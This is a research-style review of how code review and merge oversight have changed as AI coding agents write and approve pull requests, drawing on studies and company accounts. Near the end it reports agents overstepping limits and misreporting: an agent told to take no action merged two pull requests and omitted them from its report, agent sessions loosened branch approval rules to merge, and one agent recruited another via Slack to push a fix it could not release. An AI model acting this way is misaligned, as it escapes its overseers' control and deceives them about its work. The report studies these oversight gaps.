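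This comparison is more reliable than any single rate. A rough estimate for 2026 is that about half of merged agent pull requests in established public projects had no recorded review by a second person. The share with no recorded review by anyone is smaller, and the best recent figure is 12%. That figure may not apply to the rest of 2026, because it predates most of the year's growth in agent pull requests and excludes projects that received their first one after November 2025.

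Some evidence also suggests that review has become thinner since then. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that output had grown while human review comments per line of code had declined. Comment rates were far lower for what it calls automated fleet accounts. Comments per line could decline even in a project whose no-review rate stayed at 12%, if each reviewer wrote slightly less while covering much more code.

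### What a missing review means

Someone may have looked at a change even if no review was recorded. Soualhi and Suleiman examined 2,232 merged pull requests from accounts with no formal role in the project. People other than the author had reviewed 83% of the humans' pull requests and 64% of the agents'. Outsiders normally can't merge their own work, so somebody inside the project presumably decided to accept the other 36% of the agents' pull requests, though perhaps very quickly.

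An agent's bot account may also look like an outside contributor even when a maintainer gave it the task. In some of these merges, maintainers may have been accepting work they had asked for, which would make the gap between agents and people less surprising.

Chung and Hassan found that automated accounts carried out the merge on fewer than 0.1% of pull requests from Cursor, Devin and Copilot. Nearly all the merges came from people's accounts, so an unreviewed merge is more likely to be a developer accepting an agent's work than an agent accepting its own. But an agent can also use a person's account, and GitHub's logs record which account merged a change, not who decided to merge it. The data therefore don't establish the claim in Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) that when an agent has a high merge rate and a low review rate, "the agent self-merges".

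The percentage also depends on how a study defines the absence of review. Peralta and colleagues found neither feedback that led to revisions nor commits from reviewers in 79% of the 364 merged agent pull requests they read. This is close to Soualhi and Suleiman's percentage for AIDev, but it includes pull requests that a reviewer read and approved without changes.

### Private company code

None of these public studies covers private repositories, where agents probably open most of their pull requests. No one has published the share of agent changes merged without a human review across companies.

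The closest available figure comes from Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) draws on data from 22,000 developers and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. The rate of merges that neither a person nor an AI had reviewed was 31.3% higher in the high-use quarters. Faros doesn't give the starting rate, so the increase could be from 2% to 2.6% or from 40% to 53%.

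The 31.3% increase may also overstate how much review habits changed. If Faros counted unreviewed pull requests rather than calculating their share of all merges, some of the increase comes from teams merging more. Developers each merged 16.2% more pull requests, so with teams of constant size the unreviewed share would have risen by only about 13%, for example from 10% to 11.3%. But Faros counts AI review as review, and AI tools reviewed 25% of pull requests in this report, up from none in the previous one. Merges without human review could therefore have risen by more than 31.3%. The figure also covers everyone's pull requests, not just agents'. Faros says agents opened fewer than 1% of pull requests without a person starting the work.

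Bashi AI, a small London startup that makes credit-analysis software, has published a much more detailed account. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) covers 786 pull requests merged there between July and October 2026. Agents contributed to at least 84% of them. Until late September, administrators could merge without a colleague's approval. Excluding merges from dependency bots, 264 of 391 (68%) had no approval beforehand. The company enforced its approval rule from October 3, and all 263 merges into the main code after that had approval.

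By the usual measure, the share of changes merged without review had fallen to zero. But Manji, who leads the engineering team, also had transcripts of his agents' sessions, which showed that in 71 of the 263 merges (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using his GitHub account. In 57 of those, the change also showed signs of an agent's work. GitHub recorded these as one person approving another's code, although one agent had helped write the code and another had submitted the approval.

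In some of those 71 cases Manji had decided himself and the agent passed on his approval, and in others he had left the judgment to the agent, but he kept no record of which was which. The other 192 approvals came from the accounts of his two engineers, and agents may have helped with those reviews too. One of the engineers has agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings and decides whether to post it.

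## How closely do people look at the agent code they approve?

A recorded approval doesn't show how much of the change the reviewer read. Researchers infer that from signs such as how often reviewers ask for corrections, how much they write and how long they take. On public GitHub in 2025, people who reviewed many agent pull requests gradually approved more and commented less. At companies that adopted agents, however, reviews became slower and produced more comments and requests for changes.

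### Repeat reviewers approve more over time

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tested whether reviewers check agents' work less carefully after many changes have turned out fine. They studied 400 people from the AIDev dataset who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in popular repositories. Those people left 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025, and the study compared each person's earliest reviews with their latest.

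| Measure | Earlier | Later | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenth |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth |
| Comments on lines of code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth |
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | First and second half |

The approval rate is the share of reviews, not pull requests, that are approvals. If a colleague comments on the postcode fix, then requests a correction and finally approves it, she leaves three reviews, only one of which is an approval. This is why the rates are low even though most agent pull requests in these repositories merge.

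The rise of 14.5 percentage points also gives extra weight to busy reviewers, since 52 of the 400 left at least 50 reviews each. When every reviewer counts equally, the average approval rate rises from 30.5% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the second. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

The wait is measured from the opening of the pull request to the review, so it includes hours when nobody was looking at the code, and a longer wait doesn't mean that people read for longer. Yu and colleagues suggest that the wait was longer because reviewers had growing backlogs or gave routine agent work a lower priority.

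### Did reviewers relax, or did the agents improve?

Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations for the rise in approvals, including that everyone became more approving as the year went on, whatever their own experience. To test this, they fitted a statistical model for each reviewer that predicted approval from the date and the number of agent reviews the person had already done. Approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with the date for 46%. This is suggestive rather than conclusive, because experience and the date always increase together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

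The median size of agents' pull requests stayed about the same over the seven months, though the changes could have become simpler without becoming shorter.

Reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human pull requests from the same repositories, and the share that were approvals fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. For agents' pull requests, the share rose from 30.7% in January to about ten points above the human rate in June.

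The remaining explanation is that agents' code improved. All four agents with enough data received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality over time. The comparison with human pull requests can't rule this out, because better agents would raise approval for agents' work without changing the human rate. Developers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent. Among 108 people who reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin. The researchers take this as a sign that the reviewers changed, but it could also have happened because all three products improved at about the same time.

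Yu and colleagues favor habituation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They reason that a reviewer whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect as thoroughly as before. But the number of comments depends on the faults a reviewer finds as well as on effort, which weakens their argument. A reviewer may read every line of a sound change and find nothing to comment on.

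Much of the 22% decline in comments per review could have happened without anyone reading less carefully, because approvals became more common. As a rough calculation, suppose approvals never came with comments on the code. The first tenth's average of 1.01 comments would then come entirely from the 72% of reviews that weren't approvals, at 1.4 comments each. If that rate had held, the growing share of approvals would alone have lowered the average to 0.81 by the last tenth, close to the actual 0.79. Some approvals do come with comments, so the real effect must be smaller.

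The usual order of reviews may also exaggerate the trend. People tend to comment on a pull request before approving it, so a person's earliest recorded reviews probably include comments on their first pull request, and their latest probably include the approval of their last one. This can't explain the whole rise, since approval also rose across the middle of the sequence.

Agarwal and colleagues describe these findings as the opposite of their own, in which the share of agent changes merged without any human review fell sharply. But both can be true, because a project may begin to require a review of every agent change while its reviewers approve those changes more and more readily.

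### Fewer comments, but not vaguer ones

If reviewers were losing interest, their comments might become vaguer or more repetitive. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) looked for this in 10,104 comments by the same reviewers. It again found that approval rose, but it used the same reviews, so it doesn't independently confirm the first result.

Reviewers commented less often as they gained experience, but their language did not change as predicted, and their comments seem to have stayed as specific as before. The researchers measured the variety of the vocabulary, how predictable the words were, how often comments mentioned specific code, and whether comments contained a question, a suggested action or a piece of code. None of these four measures declined steadily with experience. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last.

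The researchers found a subtler change when they used software to compare the meanings of reviewers' comments. Reviewers' later comments differed from their earlier ones more than chance would predict. However, the comments changed in different ways for different reviewers, and the cause may have nothing to do with how carefully they read the code. For example, a reviewer who moves from the checkout page to the payment system will start writing about different things.

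### What people write on agents' pull requests

Counting comments can overstate how closely people examine the code. Duma and colleagues sorted human comments into three groups using text-matching rules, which agreed with manual labels for 96.5% of 800 comments. These are the results for repositories where they had both agent and human pull requests.

| Human comments | On agent pull requests | On human pull requests |
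|---|---|---|
| Instructions to an AI tool | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| Commands to test systems and similar automation | 8.5% | 4.8% |
| Everything else, including code review | 65.5% | 93.6% |
| Number of comments | 6,354 | 4,412 |

People took part in similar shares of agent and human pull requests, but they wrote fewer comments of the kind in the "everything else" row on agent ones, an average of 0.43 per pull request compared with 0.74 on human ones.

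Even that row includes routine remarks, such as reminders to rerun tests. Duma and colleagues tried to separate these from real assessments of the code, but gave up because the people labeling the remarks often disagreed. But an instruction such as "Copilot, fix the check on line 40, which rejects French postcodes" could only come from someone who understood the change.

Reviewers may also find agents' code harder to judge. Agarwal and colleagues analyzed 3,100 articles and Reddit threads about code review, most of them by software developers. Some developers wrote that clean, conventional-looking code made them less wary. Others found code hard to check when no person could explain why it was written that way. Still others had become more suspicious and read agents' work line by line. These accounts suggest why scrutiny might rise or fall, but they are opinions, and people with strong views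 are more likely to post.

### Reviews at companies became slower and stricter

Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) has better evidence about private code. The August version uses data on 718 firms from Jellyfish's software. The data cover about 300 million work events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, progress on tasks and calendar entries.

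The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all. In a hypothetical example, one firm adopts agents in March and another in September. Between February and June, the first firm's monthly pull requests rise from 100 to 130 and the second's from 100 to 107. The second firm's increase of 7 is roughly what the first would have seen without agents, so the estimated effect is 23 extra pull requests a month rather than 30.

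This method assumes that the firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that the assumption is reasonable because legal checks, security approval and trials take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with growth. The estimate would still be wrong if early adopters tended to make other changes at the same time, such as hiring new managers.

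Chen and Stratton released a revised version in November with data through August 2026. The table's August review figures come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the paper. The November figures come from Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

| Change after adopting agents | August version | November version |
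|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time (November: time to approval) | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Resolved tasks | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline significance |

In the August version, the share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes also nearly doubled, from 13% to about 25%. Pull requests didn't get significantly longer, so the increase wasn't simply due to longer changes. Agents' drafts may have needed more repair than people's, and standards may also have become stricter. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that after AI-written code caused outages, the company began requiring a senior engineer's approval for such code. Only one person on the project could give it, who looked at the junior engineer's work about once a week.

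Reviews can take longer without reviewers reading more carefully. In the November data, the wait for a reviewer grew by 59.9%, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. There were also 35.7% more pull requests, so total reading time would have more than doubled if reviewers had read throughout each review. Chen and Stratton estimate that review labor grew by only 43.4%, so much of the extra time was probably spent waiting for corrections.

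These results don't directly contradict the open-source findings. Chen and Stratton compare whole firms before and after adoption, while Yu and colleagues follow people who were already reviewing agents' work. Reviewers could become stricter when agents arrive and then relax as they get used to them. The firms also differ from volunteer projects, and Woodruff points out that companies paying for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most.

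### Why extra code doesn't all become finished work

Chen and Stratton measure finished work by counting the tasks and larger projects that firms marked as resolved in Jira, a task-tracking program. A coding task normally counts as resolved once its code is running in the product. With the August data, they could rule out an increase of more than 12% in finished work, compared with a 30% increase in lines of code. They also checked whether tasks had become larger, which would have hidden an improvement, but found no sign of this in the expected completion times of similar tasks.

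They explain the gap with a model in which software passes through coding and then review. AI raises the amount of code, but it can also change the quality of the drafts and therefore how much reviewing each one needs. A simplified version of the idea, not their own equation, is:

finished changes = the smaller of changes written and (reviewing hours ÷ hours needed per change)

Suppose a team writes 100 changes a month and has 60 hours to review them. At half an hour each, it can review them all. After adopting agents, the team writes 123 changes a month, but each takes 45 minutes to review, so it can finish only 80 in 60 hours. With 86 hours of review time, it could finish about 115. Better drafts would help even more, because if each change took half an hour to review, the team could finish 120 of the 123 in the original 60 hours.

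Firms in the study moved labor from coding to review, and reviews became slower and more demanding. These findings led Woodruff to withdraw his earlier claim that most teams had begun approving AI code without reading it. He also withdrew a claim that software teams ship with AI breaks more often, because the number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. He now thinks review is working as a safeguard under a heavy workload. The data fit that view, although bug reports are a poor measure of serious outages.

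*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar gap between code and finished software. It combined records of AI use with the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers. Together, completion tools, interactive agents and autonomous agents increased commits by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. The paper attributes this gap to human bottlenecks, which may include more than review. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* also lists product decisions, design, compliance and the release process among the steps that delay software.

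### Reading eight times as much code

Reading all the code is much harder where each engineer's output has risen eightfold, as at Anthropic. In a hypothetical team, each engineer merges 100 lines a day and a colleague spends an hour reading them, which allows 36 seconds per line. If output rose to 800 lines, the colleague would have to spend eight hours reading, cut the time to 4.5 seconds per line, or leave some of the code unread.

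| Reading time per engineer's daily output | Time per line read | Lines read | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 36 seconds | 100 | 12.5% |
| 1 hour | 4.5 seconds | 800 | 100% |
| 4 hours | 36 seconds | 400 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 36 seconds | 800 | 100% |

If reading time stays at an hour, reviewers must skip seven lines in every eight or read eight times as fast. Reading everything at the old pace would take a full eight-hour working day. Engineers who no longer type code might well have four hours for reading, but that would cover half the lines, or a third if agents' code takes 50% longer to check.

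However, not every line needs 36 seconds of review. If half of the 800 lines are automatically generated files or the same name changed in hundreds of places, four hours may be enough for the rest. The typical firm in Chen and Stratton's data is also far from this situation. Its lines of code grew by 44% and its review labor by an estimated 43.4%, so review labor per line hardly changed.

Hiring more reviewers is hard because people usually review code they already know. This was true of 82.8% of the reviews in the November data, according to Woodruff. A new employee can read the postcode fix but won't know that the warehouse software depends on the old postcode format. A company in Anthropic's position therefore needs other checks besides people reading code line by line.

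### Can AI reviewers fill the gap?

AI reviewers are an obvious candidate for speeding up review, since they can respond within minutes and don't get bored after many pull requests. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's simulations, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, but by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding.

AI tools wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests in AIDev's popular repositories. Their role at companies seems smaller. Pipeline Mag reports that nearly 80% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's August data had used AI review tools by March 2026, but that the tools had commented on only 10.8% of pull requests.

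There is some evidence that AI review tools find real problems. Sun and colleagues, cited by Duma and colleagues, examined more than 22,000 AI review comments and found that developers were more likely to change their code when a comment included a specific suggestion. An article collected by Agarwal and colleagues claims that one tool, CodeRabbit, catches about 82% of bugs that testers planted, with a false-alarm rate of 15%. But other developers in the collection complain that AI reviewers miss faults that appear only under heavy use, or report security holes in safe code. Chowdhury and colleagues judged most of the feedback unhelpful in the majority of the AI-only reviews they read. The tools vary in age, and current models are considerably better, so the older complaints may no longer apply.

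A more lasting objection is that an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the AI author, especially if both use the same model. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of planted bugs but only half of the serious faults that the same model failed to notice while writing the code. If 100 of an agent's changes contain such a fault, the reviewer would miss 50 of them, rather than the 20 that its score on planted bugs would suggest. A person who catches 60% of both kinds would do worse on the planted bugs but better on the agent's real mistakes. The 82% figure doesn't measure this weakness, because the testers chose the bugs.

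The best evidence here that models share weaknesses is indirect. Code from the models Veracode tested passed the check for cross-site scripting, the flaw in the earlier postcode example, less than a fifth of the time. Since so many models make this mistake, using a different company's model as the reviewer may help less than one would hope.

However, a model may recognize a flaw in review that it failed to avoid when writing code. Veracode's prompts didn't mention security, whereas a team can tell an AI reviewer to look for security flaws and let it run the finished code. One article in Agarwal and colleagues' collection describes CodeRabbit as particularly strong at detecting injection flaws, a broad category that includes cross-site scripting. That claim and Veracode's results could both be correct. To measure shared errors directly, researchers would need to give the same faulty changes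 to the model that wrote them, to other models and to people. Duma and colleagues count AI reviews but don't make this comparison.

Two different models can also share a misunderstanding that comes from their instructions. If the issue says only that the checkout page rejects postcodes with spaces, the model that writes the fix and the model that reviews it may both accept one that works only for British addresses. A colleague who knows that the shop also sells to France might catch the mistake.

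Relying on AI reviewers may also make human review harder later. Agarwal and colleagues describe a cycle in which people read less code and understand less of the system, which makes them less able to review the next change. If most human reviews depend on someone who already knows the code, a team that lets AI do nearly all the reading may eventually have nobody who knows it well enough.

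## How do companies decide which changes need a person?

Some companies no longer ask a person to approve every change. They sort changes by risk, let AI reviewers approve the routine ones and have people review the rest. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how this works on the team that builds Anthropic's coding agent. Other companies have published shorter accounts, with different rules about what an agent may approve.

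### How many changes Anthropic merges

Anthropic (2026) reported that it merged about 2,500 changes a day on average in May, and over 30,000 a day as of September, to its monorepo, a single large repository that many teams share. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's chart, which suggests that the 30,000 figure comes from the busiest day rather than a typical one.

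| 2026 | Changes merged per day |
|---|---|
| January, weekdays | About 1,000 |
| Late May, weekdays | About 3,000 |
| Mid-July, weekdays | 6,000 to 8,000 |
| Mid-August | Over 10,000 |
| Early September | About 17,000 |
| September 9 | 30,401 |

September's peak is 12 times May's average. The early September level is a fairer comparison, at about seven times May's average.

Even at that level, there are too many changes for people to read everything. At five minutes per change, reading 17,000 changes would take about 1,400 hours, or a full working day for 177 people. Manji notes that Anthropic's engineers review the intent of a change instead of every line.

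These counts exclude Claude Code's own repository. Claude writes about 90% of the code there, and the number of merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September.

### Checks that come before a person

Most review on the Claude Code team now happens before a pull request exists. Claude runs the tests, builds the program and has to show evidence that the change works, such as test output or a screenshot to compare with the design. A second agent then reads the change without seeing the first agent's working notes. For the postcode fix, the evidence might be a screenshot of the checkout page accepting a French postcode, which a colleague could check faster than the code.

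Once the pull request is open, automatic tests run, and a failure blocks the merge. Several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on whether each reported bug is real, and only the bugs they confirm appear on the pull request. Voting reduces false alarms, but it can't find a bug that none of the agents noticed. A separate AI review looks for security problems, and an unresolved finding from either review also blocks the merge.

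AI review can go on for too long. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's critique of the process, reports that one of the team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (InfoQ, 2026) mentions two other weaknesses that the team disclosed. A reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change, and the team still lacks one control.

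The team also tests its reviewer. It turns every past incident into a test case and adopts a new prompt, tool or model only if the reviewer's score goes up.

After AI has reviewed a change, a classifier decides whether it needs approval from zero, one or two people. A person must always approve changes to certain files, including those for billing, the automatic updater and continuous integration. A faulty updater could reach every user and then prevent them from receiving the fix, and anyone who can edit the continuous integration files can switch off the tests.

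The tests run again on the latest version of the main code before the merge. Anthropic's employees then use new features before the public does, and the team releases them gradually. But in the monorepo, according to Manji, Anthropic moved its automated testing to after the merge and before release, so a merged change may not have passed its tests.

### Who counts as the required person

On the Claude Code team, an agent's approval never counts as a person's, so if the classifier requires one person, no number of approvals from Claude is enough. But the rule has no effect in the lowest tier, where no person has to approve, so its protection depends on the classifier choosing the right tier. If it classified a change in how the shop stores card numbers as routine tidying, the change could be merged without a person's approval.

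The lowest tier seems to be fairly new. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reported that AI reviewers ran on nearly every pull request at the company. Manji points out that, at that time, these reviewers commented on pull requests but did not approve them.

Under a second rule, the developer who prompted an agent counts as the author of its work, so they can't approve it as an independent reviewer. GitHub applies the same rule to Copilot's pull requests.

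Neither rule guarantees independent review. The Claude Code team aims to merge most pull requests with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without increasing reverts or incidents.

Wang argues that "did a human read the code?" is an imprecise way to ask what could go wrong with a change and which check would catch it. That is reasonable for finding defects, but review also spreads knowledge, and InfoQ reports that the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

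### Can one model check its own work?

At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, looks for bugs in it and votes on the findings. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, argues in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that agents with narrow, separate tasks don't share biases and blind spots. paddo disagrees, because copies of the same model can share a blind spot.

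To test this, paddo had models redo real changes from a production repository. On one change, Anthropic's Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. OpenAI's models made repeated mistakes of their own.

paddo also checked five weeks of logs for cases where a model from another company had reviewed a change after Claude. In 29 of 51 such reviews, the second model found a serious bug. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong, so paddo has Claude check each one against the code.

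These numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. Twelve of the 29 reviews that found serious bugs were of one large pull request, and some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. The Claude reviews also ran at medium effort. Any second review may find something new, so a fair test would give the same changes another Claude review and compare the results.

Narrow tasks probably help with problems that a general reviewer wouldn't look for. They can't help when the model fails to recognize a flaw in the code it is reviewing, and the repeated failures suggest that this happens. Using a second company's model seems an easy precaution, even if 29 in 51 overstates the benefit.

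According to Clinton, Anthropic also starts new AI reviewers in a trial mode in which a person must approve their comments, and its security team tests the reviewers by trying to get malicious changes past them. People also review a sample of automatic approvals, weighted toward riskier changes.

A sample can show how often the reviewers make mistakes, but it will miss most individual mistakes. Suppose one in 1,000 automatic approvals hides a serious fault, and people read a random 100 of a day's 10,000 approvals. The day's approvals would contain ten such faults, and the readers would come across one about every ten days. They would come across more if they sampled riskier changes more often.

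Clinton also looked back at the bugs that had caused incidents on Anthropic's chatbot site, claude.ai, and estimates that today's automatic checks would have stopped roughly one in three. Those bugs escaped the checks in place at the time, so catching a third of them would be an improvement. But the estimate may be too high if Anthropic developed the current checks using the same incidents, as the Claude Code team does with its reviewer.

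### What falling reverts show

While merges to Claude Code's repository more than doubled, the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Wang uses reverts and incidents to check that the team is saving time. If either rate rose, the time people saved on reviewing would go into repairing faults.

The number of reverts can rise even when the team reverts a smaller share of its changes. Suppose the team merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 20. If merges doubled by September and the share reverted fell by 40%, the team would have reverted 24 of 2,000.

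The share of changes reverted also depends on the mix of changes. Suppose the extra 1,000 changes were tiny corrections and the team reverted two of them, while the other 1,000 were as risky as before and the team reverted 20. The share would fall from 2% to 1.1%, a drop of 45%, although no kind of change had become safer.

Better models are another possible explanation. Willison's chart shows that Anthropic released Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 between June and early September, so the code may already have been better when it reached reviewers.

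The revert count also leaves out faults that the team handles with a flag, a switch that turns off a new feature without removing its code.

Faults that take time to show up are harder to detect. One bug that got past Claude in paddo's project counted a refund twice if the payment company Stripe took too long to respond. Nobody would notice it until such a delay happened, and perhaps not until someone checked the accounts weeks later. A second let users read each other's files, which might not be noticed until an attacker tried it.

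The team published its figures on October 15, when September's changes had been in the code for two to six weeks and June's for at least fifteen. If the team counts each revert in the month the original change was merged, a fault that takes two months to appear would count against June but not yet against September. If it instead divides the reverts made in each month by that month's merges, rapid growth also lowers the share reverted, because September's total includes many changes whose faults haven't appeared yet.

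The fall in reverts is therefore good evidence that the process isn't letting through many more obvious failures per change, but much weaker evidence about security holes and faults that only rare events trigger.

Data from other companies are less encouraging. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani, who also co-wrote the Claude Code team's account, cites Faros' finding that incidents per pull request were 242.7% higher when teams used AI heavily. The two results are compatible, since many of the teams in Faros' data may have adopted agents without adding comparable checks. However, Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer, so the effect across the industry is unclear.

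### Companies with looser and stricter rules

Vercel, which hosts websites, used to require human approval for every change to its largest monorepo. The repository contains its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and customer dashboards, and receives over 400 pull requests a week. According to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, an agent now reviews and merges 58% of them, or at least 230 a week, without human review. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9 hours. Changes had evidently waited a long time for human reviewers, but the faster merges don't show whether the agent reviews code well.

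Intercom makes customer-service software. Its *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that none of the more than 100 pull requests that AI approved in the company's initial trial led to a revert. This is a small sample, because if Intercom normally reverted 2% of changes, a batch of 100 would have no reverts about 13% of the time by chance. In the first four weeks after the company expanded the system, Claude wrote 497 pull requests that went through with AI approval alone.

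Clinton reports that Intercom now approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. Its deployments doubled, while downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35%. Downtime is a more useful measure than the share of reverts because it reflects harm to users. But people presumably still approved the other 81%, so something other than automatic approval may have caused much of the improvement.

Salesforce built a system to help people review more code without handing the judgment to AI. The company's *Scaling Code Reviews* explains that AI helped developers write code faster, but pull requests then took longer to complete. Senior reviewers were switching between several large changes each day, and the usual file-by-file display hid how the parts of a change fitted together.

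Bashi AI, the startup from Manji's study, has the strictest rule of these companies. A second account must approve every change to its main branch, though agents submitted some of those approvals. One of the company's human engineers approved two agent-built changes on the condition that someone first fix an incorrect figure, but GitHub recorded ordinary approvals. Both changes merged through the lead's account without the fix.

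The company's two engineers agreed that reading a change by itself added little, while testing it against something else, such as real data or extreme values, could reveal a problem. One of them ran a new test five times and it failed three times, although it had passed in continuous integration. If this is typical, a company might gain more by having people try out a few changes than by having them read every line.

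### When agents cross a limit

Chen and Stratton describe a company that responded to outages from AI-written code by requiring a senior engineer's approval. Anthropic drew a different lesson from an incident it caught in time.

One of Anthropic's agents investigates production problems. It can read logs, write documents and post messages, but it can't release a fix. Clinton recounts that after a model upgrade, this agent used Slack to ask another Claude agent, which could write code, to push a fix. A human review stopped the change.

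Each agent's permissions were within limits, but together the agents could do something the first agent was not supposed to do alone. Clinton concludes that a company should restrict what agents can access and do, instead of relying on instructions or on beliefs about what a model can do. Agents at Anthropic still talk to each other on Slack, and the company logs their messages and actions.

Instructions also failed to stop an agent at Bashi AI from merging code. In August 2026, Manji started the agent for research and told it to take no action, but it merged two pull requests and left them out of its report. Over the following weeks, Manji's team wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents. Software fully enforced only three, and 35 were just text that a later agent would see only if someone gave it the file.

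### Who can change the rules

Anthropic now sells a similar set of tools under the name Claude Ship. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, explains that a developer can type one command to have Claude open a pull request, review it and then watch it for up to seven days, fixing failed tests and responding to comments. Whether the change may merge depends on GitHub's branch rules and an optional policy file in the repository.

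Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes the policy file. Each rule names some files, sets how many people must approve a change to them and determines whether Claude may approve it too. A rule can also depend on the size of the change or on a model's judgment of its risk. If several rules apply, the strictest one wins. The number of people is less strict than it looks, because the author can be one of them. For the invented shop, a policy might work like this:

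| Files | People required | People other than the author who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Help pages | 0 | 0 |
| Checkout page | 1 | 0 |
| Payment system | 2 | 1 |

Even a strict policy may not block any merges. The example policy starts in "observe mode", which shows the policy's decisions without enforcing them. Even outside observe mode, the policy can stop a merge only if the team makes it a required check in GitHub. Anthropic's separate AI review always reports a neutral result, according to Anthropic's *Code Review*, so a serious finding doesn't block a merge unless the team sets that up.

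By default, customers also don't get the Claude Code team's rule about agents' approvals. If a GitHub branch rule requires one approval and the policy lets Claude approve, Claude's approval can meet that requirement. The policy doesn't start a review by itself, so Claude could approve an unreviewed change.

A team can require approval from a code owner, someone it has listed as responsible for particular files. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends keeping this requirement. Manji proposes listing only people as code owners. Agents could then still comment and approve, but their approvals wouldn't satisfy the rule. This works only if agents can't use those people's accounts.

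Anyone who can merge a policy file into the main code can turn on Claude Approvals, and an owner of the company's Claude account can turn it off everywhere. The system reads the policy from the main code, so a pull request can't loosen the rules that apply to it. But once a looser policy merges, it applies to every later change, so policy files need at least as much protection as the riskiest code.

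*We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* describes a system in which AI can approve low-risk changes, but high-risk ones need approval from a person other than the author. Changes to the script that sorts them count as high-risk, so an agent can't redefine what needs a person without a person's approval. Claude Ship's command similarly won't commit files that set rules for agents or for GitHub, so the developer has to commit them by hand.

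Settings outside the repository need protection too. At Bashi AI, agents used the lead's account, which could also change the branch rules. On September 25, one agent session exempted administrators from the approval rule. It and the agents it had started then merged nine pull requests before restoring the rule about two hours later. On September 29, a script reduced the required number of approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the requirement ten seconds later.

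The team then suspended the rule for individual merges during a security repair, which it logged as an emergency. That left a merge script as the only check, and it misread the test results. It recorded four changes as passing, although three had failed and the fourth's test hadn't started before the merge. Manji now recommends that agents keep permission to open and merge pull requests, but that only people be able to change the branch rules.

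## How much of the software in use did agents write?

Developers wrote most of today's software before coding agents became common, so agents' share of all existing code is probably still small, even at companies where they write most new code. No one seems to have directly counted that share across the industry, but a simple calculation gives a rough idea of how large it is and how quickly it could grow.

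### From new code to existing code

Suppose a company starts the year with 100,000 lines of code, none of them by AI. During the year it adds 20,000 lines, 75% of them from AI, and deletes 10,000 of the old ones. It ends the year with 110,000 lines, of which AI wrote 15,000, or about 14%. The general formula is:

AI's share of all code after one year = a × n ÷ (1 − d + n)

Here a is AI's share of new code, n is the amount of new code as a fraction of the old stock, and d is the fraction of the old stock that developers delete. In the example, a is 0.75, Google's figure for its own new code. The values of n (0.2) and d (0.1) are assumptions, and real values vary a lot. A new app may double in size in a month, while a mature library may barely change in a year.

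AI also lets developers produce more code, which raises n. The table keeps the other two values the same.

| New lines in the year | AI's lines | All lines at the end | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 15,000 | 110,000 | 14% |
| 40,000 | 30,000 | 130,000 | 23% |
| 80,000 | 60,000 | 170,000 | 35% |
| 160,000 | 120,000 | 250,000 | 48% |

The last row shows an eightfold increase in output, similar to the increase in lines merged per engineer at Anthropic. AI's share grows more slowly than output because the total amount of code grows too. But if output rose that much, AI would probably write more than 75% of the new code. If people kept writing 5,000 lines a year and AI wrote the other 155,000, AI's share of all the code would be 62%.

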